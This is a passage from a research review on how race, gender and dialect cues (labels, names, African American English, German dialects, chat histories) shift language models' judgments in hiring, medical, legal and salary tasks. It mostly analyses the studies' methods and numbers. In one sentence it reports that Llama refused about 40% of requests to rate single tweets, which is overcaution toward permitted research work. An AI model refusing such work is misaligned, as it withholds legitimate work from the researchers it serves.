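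*Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs* (Kitahara and Yamaguchi, September 2026) reports a related test on recruitment. Six small models played job seekers and rated their interest in job advertisements from 1 to 10. Some advertisements welcomed applicants from underrepresented backgrounds, while others used phrases such as "seamless cultural fit", which can be a coded way of excluding people. The researchers stated the job seeker's race in some prompts and replaced it with "not specified" in others.

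| Stated race | Interest, inclusive wording | Interest, coded wording | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not specified | 8.18 | 7.45 | −0.73 |
| White | 8.11 | 7.42 | −0.68 |
| Asian American | 8.43 | 7.35 | −1.08 |
| Hispanic American | 8.52 | 7.27 | −1.25 |
| Black or African American | 8.48 | 6.88 | −1.60 |

Coded wording lowered interest by 0.73 points when no race was stated and by 1.60 when the job seeker was labeled Black. Kitahara and Yamaguchi attribute the extra 0.87 to the label. Their table supports this, but about a third of the 0.87 comes from greater interest in the inclusive advertisements, which rose from 8.18 to 8.48 with the Black label. The other 0.57 comes from lower interest in the coded advertisements.

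This is good evidence that a label can change a model's answers, and that the surrounding text can determine the direction of the change. It isn't evidence that labels matter more than names, because no name varied along with the label, so deleting the label removed the whole signal of race. The answers were also about how a job seeker would feel, and a Black applicant might well be put off by talk of "cultural fit".

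When the same models played recruiters, a stated race had a larger effect. With inclusive wording, they scored Black candidates 8.45 and white candidates 7.16. With coded wording, the scores were almost equal, at 6.25 and 6.16. The researchers did not repeat the label-removal test in this role.

### When each signal matters more

JEV's results depend on the task as well as the group. In *Are AI Decision Models Biased?*, Imperatrice, Kameneva and colleagues (2026) asked the same version of JEV to suggest an opening price for a car buyer. They used 125 names, about 21 for each combination of three ethnic groups and two genders. One prompt gave only the name, and the other added a label such as "a Hispanic man".

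Here the label mattered more for race. With names alone, there was no clear difference in price between white buyers and Black or Hispanic buyers. With the label added, JEV's average price for Black buyers was $12.30 lower than for white buyers, or about 0.04% on a car costing roughly $29,550. Every group's average price was higher with labels than with names alone, so adding any label may itself have had an effect, much as adding any name did on the CVs. But the researchers ran the two versions separately and can't rule out that the service changed in between.

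Young and Matthews found a similar result with medical cases. They expected names to reveal a bias against Black and Hispanic patients that explicit labels might hide, but found no such bias. Across 17 models, none of 1,386 comparisons remained significant after correction for the number of tests in the whole study. Six remained significant under a weaker correction that covered only a single model's tests. All six used labels, and in each the model gave a Black patient a higher pain rating or offered an opioid more often than it did for a white man.

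Even there, the difference between labels and names is smaller than it looks from a count of significant results. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash rated Black men's pain about 0.15 points higher on a ten-point scale when the prompt stated their race, and 0.14 points higher when it gave only a name. Only the first result was still significant after the correction.

The label seems to matter more when a model favors the stated group, as JEV did with African candidates and DeepSeek did with Black patients. This fits the idea that training against discrimination makes models respond to the words themselves. The name can matter more when it conveys something the label leaves out, which may be what happened with JEV's Asian candidates. It can also matter more when the model reacts to almost any change in a name, as the embedding models did. Neither pattern is reliable. On JEV, names helped Black and Hispanic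 candidates slightly more than labels did.

In the largest of these tests on recent models, both effects were usually small. JEV's score differences never exceeded 0.37 points out of 100, less than the typical variation between two readings of the same CV. The gender preference Rozado found was larger in practical terms: without the gender field, the models still chose the woman over an equally qualified man about 54 times in 100. The small models that Kitahara and Yamaguchi tested as recruiters showed the largest label effect, up to 1.3 points on a ten-point scale. In the medical cases, the choice of model mattered far more than either signal. The same white male patients received the high opioid dose in 6% to 93% of responses, depending on the model and its settings.

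## Dialect as the signal: matched guise probing

An employer can delete a name or an ethnicity field from an application, but an applicant's dialect is part of the writing. It can show in a cover letter, a chat with a screening tool or old social-media posts. African American English, for example, has its own consistent grammar, in which "she be drinking" means she usually drinks. Many Black Americans don't write this way, and those who do may avoid it when they apply for a job, so the dialect signals a narrower group than the word "Black" does.

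*AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect* (Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues, 2024) tested how language models respond to dialect. It is the main evidence that training can improve what a model writes about a named group without removing the model's bias against that group's dialect.

### From listeners to probabilities

Matched guise probing comes from sociolinguistics, the study of how language varies between social groups. In the matched guise technique, which dates from 1960, people listen to recordings in two languages or dialects and judge the speakers' intelligence, honesty or other traits. In the stricter version, one person records both, so listeners unknowingly judge the same speaker twice. Americans who hear African American English in such experiments can often tell that the speaker is Black, and they attach racial stereotypes to that person.

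Matched guise probing replaces the recordings with text. Hofmann and colleagues used 2,019 tweets in African American English, each with a translation into Standard American English. For example, "I be so happy when I wake up" becomes "I am so happy when I wake up". They put each version into a prompt such as "A person who says [tweet] tends to be" and recorded the probability the model gave to each of 37 adjectives as the next word. They also used unpaired tweets in the two dialects, because people who write in different dialects tend to write about different things.

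For paired tweets, the association between an adjective *x* and the dialect is:

*q*(*x*) = (1/*n*) × Σ ln [ *p*(*x* | dialect version of tweet *i*) / *p*(*x* | standard version of tweet *i*) ]

Here *n* is the number of pairs, and the sum runs over all of them. Suppose there are two pairs. In the first, a model gives "lazy" a probability of 0.6% after the dialect tweet and 0.3% after its translation, so the ratio is 2 and its logarithm is 0.693. In the second, the probabilities are 0.20% and 0.25%, so the ratio is 0.8 and its logarithm is −0.223. The association is the average of the two logarithms, 0.235, which means that "lazy" is typically about 26% more probable after the dialect version.

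If a model often writes "lazy" regardless of the prompt, both probabilities rise by the same factor and the ratio stays the same. This is a strength of the formula, but it also means the score doesn't show how rare a word is. In the example, the model would call the writer lazy less than 1% of the time in either dialect.

### Adjectives for a dialect and for a race

Hofmann and colleagues tested 12 models: four sizes of GPT-2, two of RoBERTa, four of T5, and one version each of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Developers have long since replaced all of them, so the results don't measure current models.

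The adjectives came from the Princeton Trilogy, three studies from 1933, 1951 and 1969 in which Americans picked the five words that best described an ethnic group. Other researchers repeated the study in 2012. To find out what the models associated with a race when it was named, Hofmann and colleagues replaced the tweets with prompts such as "The black person is" and "The white person is". They call these associations overt and those with the dialect covert, which matches the distinction between explicit and implicit signals.

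| Who or what was tested | Signal | Strongest associations |
|---|---|---|
| People, 1933 | Race named | lazy, ignorant, musical, religious, stupid |
| People, 2012 | Race named | loud, loyal, musical, religious, aggressive |
| GPT-2 | Race named | dirty, suspicious, radical, persistent, aggressive |
| GPT-2 | Dialect | dirty, stupid, rude, ignorant, lazy |
| GPT-4 | Race named | passionate, intelligent, ambitious, artistic, brilliant |
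| GPT-4 | Dialect | suspicious, aggressive, loud, rude, ignorant |

GPT-4's five strongest associations were all favorable when the prompt named the race and all unfavorable when it used the dialect instead. GPT-3.5 showed the same split.

The paper's best-known claim is that the models' associations with the dialect were more negative than any stereotype of African Americans that researchers have recorded in people. This doesn't show that the models were more prejudiced than people against the dialect, because the models responded to tweets, while people in the four Princeton studies answered questions about a named race. When the models also answered questions about a named race, all except GPT-2 were more favorable than people had been in any of those studies. People who read the same tweets might choose harsh adjectives too. In an earlier experiment, listeners found a Black speaker giving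 an alibi less trustworthy and more criminal when the alibi was in African American English than when it was in Standard American English.

### Jobs and verdicts

Hofmann and colleagues next replaced the adjectives with 84 occupations. The models linked the dialect most strongly with jobs such as cook, soldier and guard, and least with psychologist, professor and economist. Among the 65 jobs with a prestige rating (on a 1 to 9 scale), a 0.1 increase in the association score corresponded to a rating about 0.8 points lower. The association explained 19% of the variation in prestige.

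*Dialect prejudice predicts AI decisions about people's character, employability, and criminality* (Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues, 2024), an earlier version of the paper, reports results for each model. The link with prestige was clear in GPT-2, RoBERTa and T5. In GPT-3.5 it was about a ninth as steep as in GPT-2, and chance could easily explain it. GPT-4 was not part of this test because OpenAI revealed only its five most probable words. Clear evidence for the link therefore comes only from the oldest models, and not from the two that OpenAI had trained with human feedback.

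The evidence on criminal judgments does cover those two models. One prompt described a person accused of an unspecified crime, quoted a tweet as the person's statement and asked for a conviction or an acquittal. Another described a first-degree murderer and asked for a life sentence or death. The researchers adjusted each outcome's probability for how likely the model was to choose that outcome's word without a tweet, and counted the outcome with the higher adjusted probability as the model's decision.

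| Model | Convicted, dialect | Convicted, standard | Death sentence, dialect | Death sentence, standard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 67.3% | 63.6% | 39.4% | 29.2% |
| RoBERTa | 72.7% | 60.9% | 33.4% | 30.0% |
| T5 | not tested | not tested | 13.1% | 13.0% |
| GPT-3.5 | 52.5% | 34.5% | 41.0% | 30.2% |
| GPT-4 | 49.8% | 35.3% | 10.5% | 6.2% |
| All models | 68.7% | 62.1% | 27.7% | 22.8% |

GPT-4's 14.5-point gap in convictions equals about 0.60 in log odds, more than twice the gap between white and Black names that Gao, Jiang and Yan found in GPT-3.5's hiring decisions. But the model's only evidence was tweets unrelated to any crime, and dialect would probably matter less if the model also had a full case file. The pattern also had exceptions, as the smaller version of RoBERTa and the second-smallest T5 chose the death penalty more often for writers of Standard American English.

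### What human feedback changed

In training with human feedback, a common form of post-training, people judge a model's answers and the developer trains the model to produce more of the kind they prefer. Hofmann and colleagues examined how this affects stereotypes by comparing GPT-3, which had no such training, with GPT-3.5, which did.

The study used two measures. Stereotype strength is the average association score of the adjectives that people chose for African Americans in 1933, minus the average for the other adjectives. Favorability is the average rating of a model's top five adjectives on a scale from −2 to 2.

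| Measure | Signal | GPT-3, no human feedback | GPT-3.5, human feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stereotype strength | Race named | 0.135 | −0.119 |
| Stereotype strength | Dialect | 0.153 | 0.187 |
| Favorability | Race named | −0.221 | 1.047 |
| Favorability | Dialect | −1.146 | −1.029 |

Both changes for a named race were statistically significant, unlike those for the dialect. When the prompt named the race, "brilliant", "imaginative" and "artistic" replaced "aggressive", "loud" and "lazy". When only the dialect signaled the race, "lazy" and "dirty" were among the top five words both before and after.

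Hofmann and colleagues write that feedback training widens the discrepancy between the two kinds of stereotype. It widened because the answers about a named race improved, while the response to the dialect did not clearly get worse. They suggest this happened because developers know about open racism and remove much of it, but common datasets for feedback training contain no examples that would teach a model to treat the two dialects equally.

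This evidence is persuasive, but it comes from only one pair of models, and OpenAI may have changed more than the feedback training between them. Each average also covers only nine prompts, so a modest improvement for the dialect could have gone undetected.

The evidence on model size is weaker. Hofmann and colleagues conclude that larger models were more biased against the dialect and less biased against a named race. Stereotype strength for the dialect rose from 0.005 in the smallest version of T5 to 0.113 in the largest, and from 0.118 to 0.166 in RoBERTa. In GPT-2 it barely changed, from 0.087 to 0.089, although the largest version has about 13 times as many parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) as the smallest. GPT-3.5 had the highest value, but it was also the only model in that comparison with feedback training, so its size may not be the cause.

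### What else a dialect conveys

Hofmann and colleagues interpret the results as racism that feedback training has hidden. But the models may also associate African American English with little schooling, a low income or a casual setting. If they were reacting to those associations, the training improved what they wrote about Black people and left a separate bias against nonstandard writing unchanged, rather than hiding racism. An applicant who loses a job over their dialect is harmed in both cases, but a developer needs to know which bias a model has, because training it to disregard race would do little about a bias against nonstandard writing.

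None of the experiments asked the models what race they inferred from the tweets. Like OLMo-2, the models may have responded to the dialect without inferring a race.

The translations also differ from the originals in more than dialect. They often tidy the punctuation and spelling. In one, "I'm finna go to sleep", which means "I'm about to go to sleep", became "I am finally going to sleep". In another, the translator replaced a casually used racial slur with "guy". A model that calls the writer of the original tweet rude may be reacting to the slur.

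People wrote both sets of unpaired tweets spontaneously, and the Standard English ones include swearing too. The gap in convictions was 2.7 points with these tweets, down from 8.5 with the paired ones, as one would expect if tidier translations had inflated it. But the gap in death sentences grew from 3.0 points to 8.5. Tidier translations therefore can't fully explain the gaps, though the unpaired tweets also differ in topic.

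Hofmann and colleagues ran several controls to test whether any dialect, or any departure from Standard American English, would have the same effect. The values below are stereotype strengths measured against Standard American English.

| Text | Stereotype strength |
|---|---|
| Stories in African American English | 0.029 |
| The same stories in Appalachian English | 0.015 |
| The same stories in Indian English | 0.006 |
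| Tweets in African American English | 0.097 |
| Standard tweets with random errors | 0.048 |
| "She finna help" | 0.070 |
| The Southern "fixin to" in place of "finna" | 0.033 |
| "He am going", an error that is not part of the dialect | −0.005 |

The researchers compared "finna" with "she's gonna help", which is also informal, so informality alone can't explain the 0.070. Each of the eight dialect features they tested separately had some effect on average, and sentences with at least three features had more than twice the effect of sentences with one. The models predicted the tweets with random errors less well than the dialect tweets, yet stereotyped the writers of the tweets with errors less, so difficulty understanding the dialect is an unlikely cause.

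Random errors had about half the effect of African American English, and so did Appalachian English, the dialect of a mostly white region with a reputation for poverty. Some of this overlap is unavoidable, because random errors can drop the same letters and words that African American English omits, and Appalachian English shares features such as "ain't". But the overlap could also reflect a bias against people who seem poor or uneducated. No control varied class or education separately, for example by stating in the prompt that the writer had a doctorate.

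The controls for other dialects and for random errors covered only GPT-2, RoBERTa and T5. They don't show what GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 were responding to, and the claim that feedback training conceals racism is based on those two models.

A further difficulty is that the dialect test and the label test use different kinds of baseline. The dialect test compares a marked text with an unmarked one, because most published English is close to the standard dialect. A standard sentence therefore gives little information about its writer, while "she be drinking" stands out. The label test compares two marked texts, since "a white person" also draws attention to race. This difference alone could produce some of the contrast between overt and covert stereotypes. Researchers could measure this effect by adding prompts that describe "a person" with no stated race.

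### Naming a dialect instead of a race

Dialects in Germany allow researchers to study dialect discrimination outside the context of American race relations. In *Large Language Models Discriminate Against Speakers of German Dialects*, Bui, Holtermann and colleagues (2025) compared seven dialects, including Bavarian and Low German, with standard German in ten models, including GPT-5 Mini. They used 50 Wikipedia articles per dialect, and a native speaker corrected the standard German translations. Because the texts were encyclopedia articles, casual writing is unlikely to explain the results.

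Each prompt introduced two writers with either a passage by each or a description such as "Writes in Alemannic German dialect". In one task, the model assigned adjectives to the two writers. In another, it wrote short profiles of them and then made decisions such as which one should visit a stall hiring psychiatrists and which one a stall hiring farmworkers. Scores run from −1 to 1, and a score of 0.5 means that 75 out of 100 decisions followed the stereotype.

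On decisions about education, such as the one about the job stalls, GPT-5 Mini scored 0.91 from the passages alone, so about 95 in 100 decisions followed the stereotype. This score shows a consistent preference but not necessarily a strong one, because the model had to send one writer to each stall, and even a slight leaning produces a score near 1 if it is always the same. Random errors in standard German usually had less effect than real dialect. In nearly every case where the decisions of two models from the same family clearly differed in bias, the larger model was more biased.

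Naming the dialect usually produced more bias than using it. In the decision task, the two signals differed significantly in 52 of 60 comparisons, and naming the dialect had the larger effect in 88% of those. This is compatible with what Hofmann and colleagues found, although Bui and colleagues present it as the opposite. Hofmann and colleagues named a race, whereas Bui and colleagues named a dialect. Developers have worked hard on how models write about Black people, and probably much less on how they write about speakers of Alemannic.

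The same distinction matters for African American English. In *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models*, Kondapally, Smerdon and colleagues (2026) tested three newer models on the same 2,019 pairs of tweets: Llama 3.1 8B, DeepSeek-V3 and a small OpenAI model that they call GPT-4.0-mini. The models rated each tweet from 1 to 5 on 12 traits, such as intelligence and rudeness. Each tweet appeared alone in some prompts and beside its translation in others. Some prompts also named the dialect of each tweet, but none mentioned the writer's race.

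The researchers express the gaps as Cohen's *d*, the average difference between the two versions' scores divided by the standard deviation of those differences. By convention, 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. When the models rated tweets separately and without labels, all three favored the standard versions. The gap in articulateness was between 0.59 and 0.69, but the gap in determination was below 0.2.

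Showing the two versions side by side generally widened the gaps, by about 52% on average for DeepSeek-V3, which then rated the standard tweets 3.31 for articulateness on average and the dialect tweets 1.83. Naming the dialect increased the bias of DeepSeek-V3 and the OpenAI model when the tweets were side by side. When the tweets were shown separately, it made little difference overall and somewhat reduced the bias of Llama and DeepSeek-V3. The abstract's statement that labels make the bias worse therefore applies mainly to direct comparisons.

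Several details make these figures less certain. The prompts asked about the tweet's content, not its writer, and a low score for articulateness may partly be a judgment of spelling. Llama refused about 40% of the requests to rate a single tweet but 11% of the side-by-side requests, so its results for the two formats cover different sets of tweets. The OpenAI model's side-by-side scores are also hard to reconcile, because it rated the standard tweets both more articulate and more incoherent.

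Kondapally and colleagues also tried to remove the bias by training Llama to give each dialect tweet the scores it had given the tweet's translation. The gap shrank for about half of the traits and grew for others.

The bias still appears in newer tests. *From a River in Gilead to the Inference Distributions* (2026) applied association scores to ten models from several parts of the world, with scenarios about neighbors, roommates and tenants. African American English drew more negative associations in nine of the ten models when the writer was a potential neighbor, and in all ten when the writer was a potential roommate.

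### The same test for people and models

Few of these experiments include people, so it is hard to tell whether a model exaggerates a human stereotype or reproduces it. Oldenhof, Rosseel and colleagues (2026), in *Comparing Implicit and Explicit Language Attitudes toward the Dutch multiethnolect Straattaal*, tested both people and language models. Straattaal ("street language") arose among young people in Dutch cities and mixes Dutch with words from Sranan, Moroccan languages, Papiamento and English. Its word for money, for instance, is *doekoe* instead of *geld*.

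In an online experiment, 83 Dutch speakers sorted Straattaal words, standard Dutch words and names by pressing keys as fast as they could. They were much quicker when Straattaal shared a key with names such as Mohamed and Samira than when it shared one with names such as Thomas and Laura. Seven models, including GPT-5.1 and Claude 4.5 Sonnet, did a written version in which they assigned each word to one of two names. On a scale from −1 to 1, Claude scored 0.87 and GPT-5.1 scored 0.80, but Qwen3 30B scored 0.05.

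Direct questions gave similar results. People placed Straattaal 45 points closer than standard Dutch to "with migration background" on a 100-point scale, and GPT-5.1 and Claude placed it about 50 points closer. The models' direct answers about Straattaal were therefore consistent with their indirect ones, unlike GPT-4's answers about African American English. Associating Straattaal with migration is not in itself prejudice, though, since the variety arose among migrants and their children. The models also made no decisions about people.

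Stating which words were Straattaal and which names belonged to people with a migration background raised the models' scores by 0.36 on average. Forty other people who took the same written test scored 0.84, and the labels made no difference to their scores. Their scores had little room to rise, but they also seem to have recognized the categories without help. In 100 of their 160 tests, they gave every Straattaal word to the name with a migration background and every standard word to the other name.

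Oldenhof and colleagues take this as a sign that people were deliberately following a rule, although researchers often treat the written test as a measure of a model's implicit bias. The timed test and the direct ratings had a correlation of only 0.19 in people, while the written test and the direct ratings had a correlation of 0.58 in the models, even without labels. The models' result would be expected if they used the same learned associations in both tests and had no hidden attitudes separate from their stated ones.

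## Name, dialect, chat history and label compared in 14.8 million prompts

Most of the experiments on labels, names and dialects used different tasks and models, so it is hard to tell how much of the disagreement in their results comes from the cue. Tonneau and colleagues attached four kinds of cue to the same questions. In their study, the person whose group varies is the user asking for advice, not an applicant someone else is judging.

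### The same question with four cues

The questions concern health, pay and law, and extend a set that Matthew Kearney, Reuben Binns and Yarin Gal compiled in 2025. One user has had unexplained weight loss for two days and asks whether to see a doctor. Another has an offer to work as a software engineer in Seattle and asks what starting salary to request. A third gets no overtime pay and asks whether the employer is breaking the law. The model had to answer "yes", "no" or a dollar figure. The researchers varied the symptoms, jobs and cities to produce 14,440 questions whose correct answers should not depend on the user's race or gender.

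For names and labels, the researchers put a line before the question that imitates a chatbot's stored memory, such as "User name is Tyrone" or "User is a Black male". The first names came from three lists published by Elder and Hayes, Rosenman and colleagues, and Tzioumis. For chat history, they inserted a real conversation between a chatbot and an American from the group. For dialect, GPT-5 nano translated the question itself into African American English, so "I have had tremors for a week" became "I been having tremors for a week". A native speaker checked all 546 phrases that made up the translated questions and corrected two.

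Llama 3.1 8B, OLMo-2 7B and GPT-5.2 (with reasoning switched off) answered the questions. Names and chat histories account for 14.4 million of the 14.8 million prompts, while dialect accounts for only 14,440, one translation per question.

### Whether two cues change the same answers

Tonneau and colleagues first measured how much each cue changed the answer to each question:

shift = average answer with the cue − average answer without a cue

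A "yes" counts as 1 and a "no" as 0. If a model recommends a doctor 60% of the time without a cue and 75% of the time with Black names, the shift for that question is 15 points. Each cue has a list of thousands of shifts, and the correlation between two lists shows whether the cues affect the same questions in the same direction. Two cues can have a correlation of 1 even if one cue's shifts are all three times as large as the other's.

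| Cues compared, same racial group | Average correlation of shifts |
|---|---|
| Names from different lists | 0.99 |
| Chat histories from different collections | 0.92 |
| Names and labels | 0.84 |
| Chat history and other kinds of cue | 0.70 |
| Dialect and other kinds of cue | 0.49 |

The lists share few names, so the 0.99 suggests that the choice of list matters little. The lower figures suggest that a label, a dialect and a chat history are not interchangeable ways of telling a model that a user is Black.

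Some of this pattern comes from the calculation, however, because every shift is measured against the same answers without a cue. Suppose no cue has any effect, and a model answers yes to a borderline question half the time. If it happens to answer no without a cue, every cue will seem to make a yes more likely. The shifts for two name lists, each averaged over 100 Black names, would therefore have a correlation close to 1. The dialect has only one version of each question, so its answers vary by chance as much as the baseline answers do, and its expected correlation with the name lists would be 1/√2, or about 0.71. The observed correlation of 0.49 is lower, which suggests that dialect does affect the answers differently from names, but the contrast with 0.99 exaggerates the difference.

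The kind of cue mattered more than the group it signaled. Shifts for Black and white users correlated at 0.98 when the kind of cue was the same, while shifts for users of the same race correlated at 0.66 when the kinds of cue differed. In a test that ran the same prompts through GPT-5.2 five times, with 150 questions per task, the average recommended salary ranged from $81,700 to $93,600 depending on the kind of cue. The standard deviation of each average across the five runs was at most about $700, so chance can't explain that range.

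### When the gap changes direction

To measure bias, Tonneau and colleagues divided the average outcome for Black users by the average for white users. A ratio of 0.95 on the legal questions means that if white users get a "yes" 40% of the time, Black users get one 38% of the time. For dialect, the average for white users comes from the standard English questions without a cue.

The three tasks and three models make nine combinations, which the researchers call cells. They counted a sign reversal in a cell if one cue gave a ratio above 1, another gave a ratio below 1, and the two 95% confidence intervals did not overlap. For example, ratios of 1.03 (interval 1.02 to 1.04) and 0.97 (0.96 to 0.98) would count as a reversal.

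| Task | Model | Lowest ratio | Highest ratio | Reversal | Cues that disagree with the majority |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Health | GPT-5.2 | 0.993 | 1.077 | yes | 5 of 8 |
| Health | Llama 3.1 | 0.983 | 1.025 | yes | 1 of 8 |
| Health | OLMo-2 | 1.001 | 1.075 | no | 0 of 8 |
| Legal | GPT-5.2 | 0.959 | 1.024 | yes | 3 of 7 |
| Legal | Llama 3.1 | 0.950 | 1.000 | yes | 1 of 8 |
| Legal | OLMo-2 | 0.984 | 1.063 | yes | 5 of 8 |
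| Salary | GPT-5.2 | 0.999 | 1.018 | yes | 3 of 8 |
| Salary | Llama 3.1 | 0.994 | 1.015 | yes | 1 of 8 |
| Salary | OLMo-2 | 0.920 | 1.006 | yes | 4 of 8 |

Eight of the nine cells had a reversal for race, and eight had one for gender. But both ratios in a reversal can be close to 1. Llama's legal advice counts as a reversal even though its highest ratio rounds to 1.000, so in practice some cues showed a gap and at least one showed none. Only three of the eight racial reversals had gaps of at least 1% in both directions.

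The last column shows how often an auditor who used a single cue would reach a different conclusion from the most common one across all cues. This happened in 23 of 71 cases (32.4%) for race and in 22.6% of cases for gender. Tonneau and colleagues say that such an auditor would misstate the direction of the gap, which is too strong. They allowed three conclusions (the model favors Black users, favors white users or treats them equally), so some of the 23 cues may have shown no gap where the most common conclusion was that there was one. In two cells, five of eight cues disagree with the "majority" conclusion, which could not happen if there were only two possible conclusions.

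Results for dialect differed from the majority in six of the nine cells and results for chat history in five, while results for names rarely did. This is partly because the three name lists gave almost identical results but counted as three of the eight votes, so the majority was likely to match them.

### How often the model infers the group

The results may differ because some cues signal race more clearly than others. Tonneau and colleagues showed the models the prompts again and asked whether the user was Black, white or unknown. The table gives the percentage of prompts with a Black cue for which the model answered "Black".

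| Cue | Llama 3.1 | OLMo-2 | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label | 99.4 | 65.1 | 99.3 |
| Dialect | 14.5 | 0.0 | 9.7 |
| Names, Rosenman and colleagues | 11.2 | 0.0 | 35.6 |
| Names, Tzioumis | 4.7 | 0.0 | 11.9 |
| Names, Elder and Hayes | 4.7 | 0.0 | 8.6 |
| Chat history, two collections | 0.1 and 1.7 | 0.0 | 0.2 |

GPT-5.2 recognized the names in the Rosenman list, such as Jamarcus and Laquanda, about four times as often as those in the Elder and Hayes list. The second list includes Jackson, Naomi and Natasha, names that many white Americans also have.

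If names have smaller effects than labels only because missed inferences dilute them, these rates predict how much smaller:

expected effect of a name = share of names from which the model infers the group × effect of the label

If a label raises the chance of a yes by 10 percentage points and a model infers race from 20% of the names, the names should raise it by 0.2 × 10 = 2 points on average. At GPT-5.2's actual inference rates, the same 10-point label effect would imply effects of 0.9 to 3.6 points for names, about 1 point for dialect and 0.02 points for chat history.

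Dilution can shrink a gap but can't reverse its sign, because a fraction of a positive effect is still positive. It also can't explain OLMo-2's response to dialect. The model's inference rate was zero, so the predicted effect is also zero. But its Black-to-white ratios for dialect were 1.04 and 1.08 on the two yes-or-no tasks and 0.92 on salaries, so it recommended 8% less pay to users who wrote in the dialect.

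The inference rates are uncertain. Models had to choose the more plausible race given the language patterns of the American population, which may have pushed doubtful cases toward "white". Models may also register a group without naming it when asked. Neplenbroek, Bisazza and Fernández (2025), in *Reading Between the Prompts*, tested conversations that contained stereotypes about a group but never stated the user's group. The models named the stereotyped group in no more than 2% of their direct answers, even though the researchers found signs of the assumption in the models' internal activity. OLMo-2's zero therefore rules out a reported inference, but the model may still associate the dialect with Black speakers internally.

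### What else each cue adds to the prompt

The other possible reason is that the cues convey other attributes along with a person's group, such as social class or informality. Tonneau and colleagues measured something simpler, the Flesch–Kincaid grade, which uses sentence and word length to estimate how many years of American schooling a reader needs. They did not measure class or informality.

Questions without a cue had an average reading grade of 6.1. Dialect lowered it by 0.7, names raised it by 1.1 to 1.3, and labels raised it by 1.6. Chat histories raised it by about 5 grades. They also made the prompts four to seven times as long and much more positive in tone, because they included the earlier chatbot's cheerful replies. The type of cue explained 45% of the variation in reading grade across all the prompts.

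These differences can help explain why a chat history changes a model's advice more than a name does, whatever the user's race. They are less useful for explaining a gap between Black and white users with the same kind of cue, because "User name is Tyrone" and "User name is Todd", for example, are about equally easy to read. Dialect is the exception, because only the Black version rewrites the question. The translations also changed some place names, such as Chicago to "Chi-Town", which makes a question about salary sound more casual as well as more Black.

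To compare the two explanations, the researchers ran a regression for each model and task:

response = typical answer to the question + *a* × inferred race + *b* × cued race + *c* × reading grade

The regression compares versions of the same question because typical answers differ between questions. In the table, *a* and *b* give the difference between Black and white, and *c* gives the change for each additional grade. The health and legal figures are percentage points.

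| Model | Task | Inferred race (*a*) | Cued race (*b*) | Reading grade (*c*) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 | Health | +5.0 | +0.4 | −1.2 |
| Llama 3.1 | Legal | +4.2 | −1.5 | −2.3 |
| Llama 3.1 | Salary | +$427 | +$164 | +$110 |
| OLMo-2 | Health | −0.8 | 0.0 | +0.4 |
| OLMo-2 | Legal | +4.8 | +0.2 | +3.7 |
| OLMo-2 | Salary | +$339 | +$150 | +$400 |
| GPT-5.2 | Health | 0.0 | +1.3 | +0.5 |
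| GPT-5.2 | Legal | −0.4 | −1.0 | −0.2 |
| GPT-5.2 | Salary | +$1,239 | +$238 | −$254 |

The coefficient for inferred race was statistically significant in seven of the nine cells, and in all seven it was larger than the coefficient for cued race. GPT-5.2 recommended $1,239 more when it inferred that the user was Black, but only $238 more for a Black cue itself. This would be expected if a cue works mainly through the group the model infers.

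The regression is weaker evidence for that than it seems, because the inferences were not randomly assigned. Labels trigger an inference far more often than other cues do, and the regression does not account for the type of cue. In the extreme case, OLMo-2 inferred a Black user only from labels, so its coefficient for inferred race can't separate the effect of the inference from the effect of the label itself.

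The coefficients also depend on what else the regression includes. For OLMo-2's legal advice, the coefficient for inferred race is −1.5 points on its own but +4.8 points with cued race and reading grade added. For Llama's legal advice, further controls such as length and politeness reduced the coefficient for inferred race from about 4 points to 0.4. The coefficient for reading grade has opposite signs for Llama's and OLMo-2's legal advice, which suggests that reading grade stands in for other differences between the cues. It is significant in all nine cells, but almost any effect would be significant in a sample this large. The full regression explained less than 5% of the variation in Llama's answers to the health and legal questions, and about 0.1% for salaries.

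### Chat histories and their topics

Weeber, Neplenbroek and colleagues (2026), in *One Persona, Many Cues, Different Results*, ran a similar comparison at the same time, without dialect, using seven models and 10.5 million responses. They put names and labels in two places, the user's message and the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions to the model). They also compared real chat histories with ones a language model had written.

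Weeber and colleagues found correlations of 0.91 to 0.96 between cues. Tonneau and colleagues reported lower figures, largely because they correlated shifts from a baseline, whereas Weeber and colleagues correlated the answers themselves. A model will recommend a higher salary for a software engineer than for a cashier whatever the cue, so the answers correlate strongly even if the cues have quite different effects.

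The measured gaps between groups varied much more from cue to cue. Across 24 combinations of a task with age, gender or race, labels in the user's message produced significant differences in 20, real chat histories in nine, and names in the system prompt in one. Weeber and colleagues suggest that a model treats a user's statement of their own group as a request to tailor the answer. For race, labels and chat histories sometimes produced gaps in opposite directions, for example when the models judged who was at fault in a personal dispute.

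The result for chat histories rests on only five conversations per group, and the researchers did not control their topics. A gap between two groups could therefore reflect the topics of a few conversations. Neplenbroek, Sarti and colleagues (2026) examined this possibility in *Topics as Proxies for Sociodemographics*, using about 34,500 conversations and three models. They added the same kinds of advice questions to the end of each conversation and compared the answers.

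Where the groups differed significantly in recommended salary, the gap between the two most different groups averaged $342 and never exceeded $883. Individual conversations could differ by as much as $20,000. The conversation's topic was generally the best predictor of the advice. Talking about luxury travel led to higher recommended salaries, while talking about a tight budget or a job search led to lower ones. For Google's Gemma 3 12B, the average difference in recommended salary between two users was:

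| | Same group | Different groups |
|---|---|---|
| Same topic | $1,483 | $1,508 |
| Different topics | $1,677 | $1,681 |

The salaries for two users from the same group who discussed the same topic differed by $1,483. Changing the topic added $173 to $194 to that difference, and changing the group added only $4 to $25, so most of the variation came from something other than topic or group. The 22 topics in this comparison were broad, and the researchers could predict salaries better in a second collection with 560 narrower topics.

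The topics a group's members discuss can still put them at a disadvantage. Younger users talk about job searches more often, which helps explain why they received slightly lower salary recommendations. But including topic in the analysis reduced the influence of users' group characteristics by only about 15%, so topic explains a modest part of the already small gaps.

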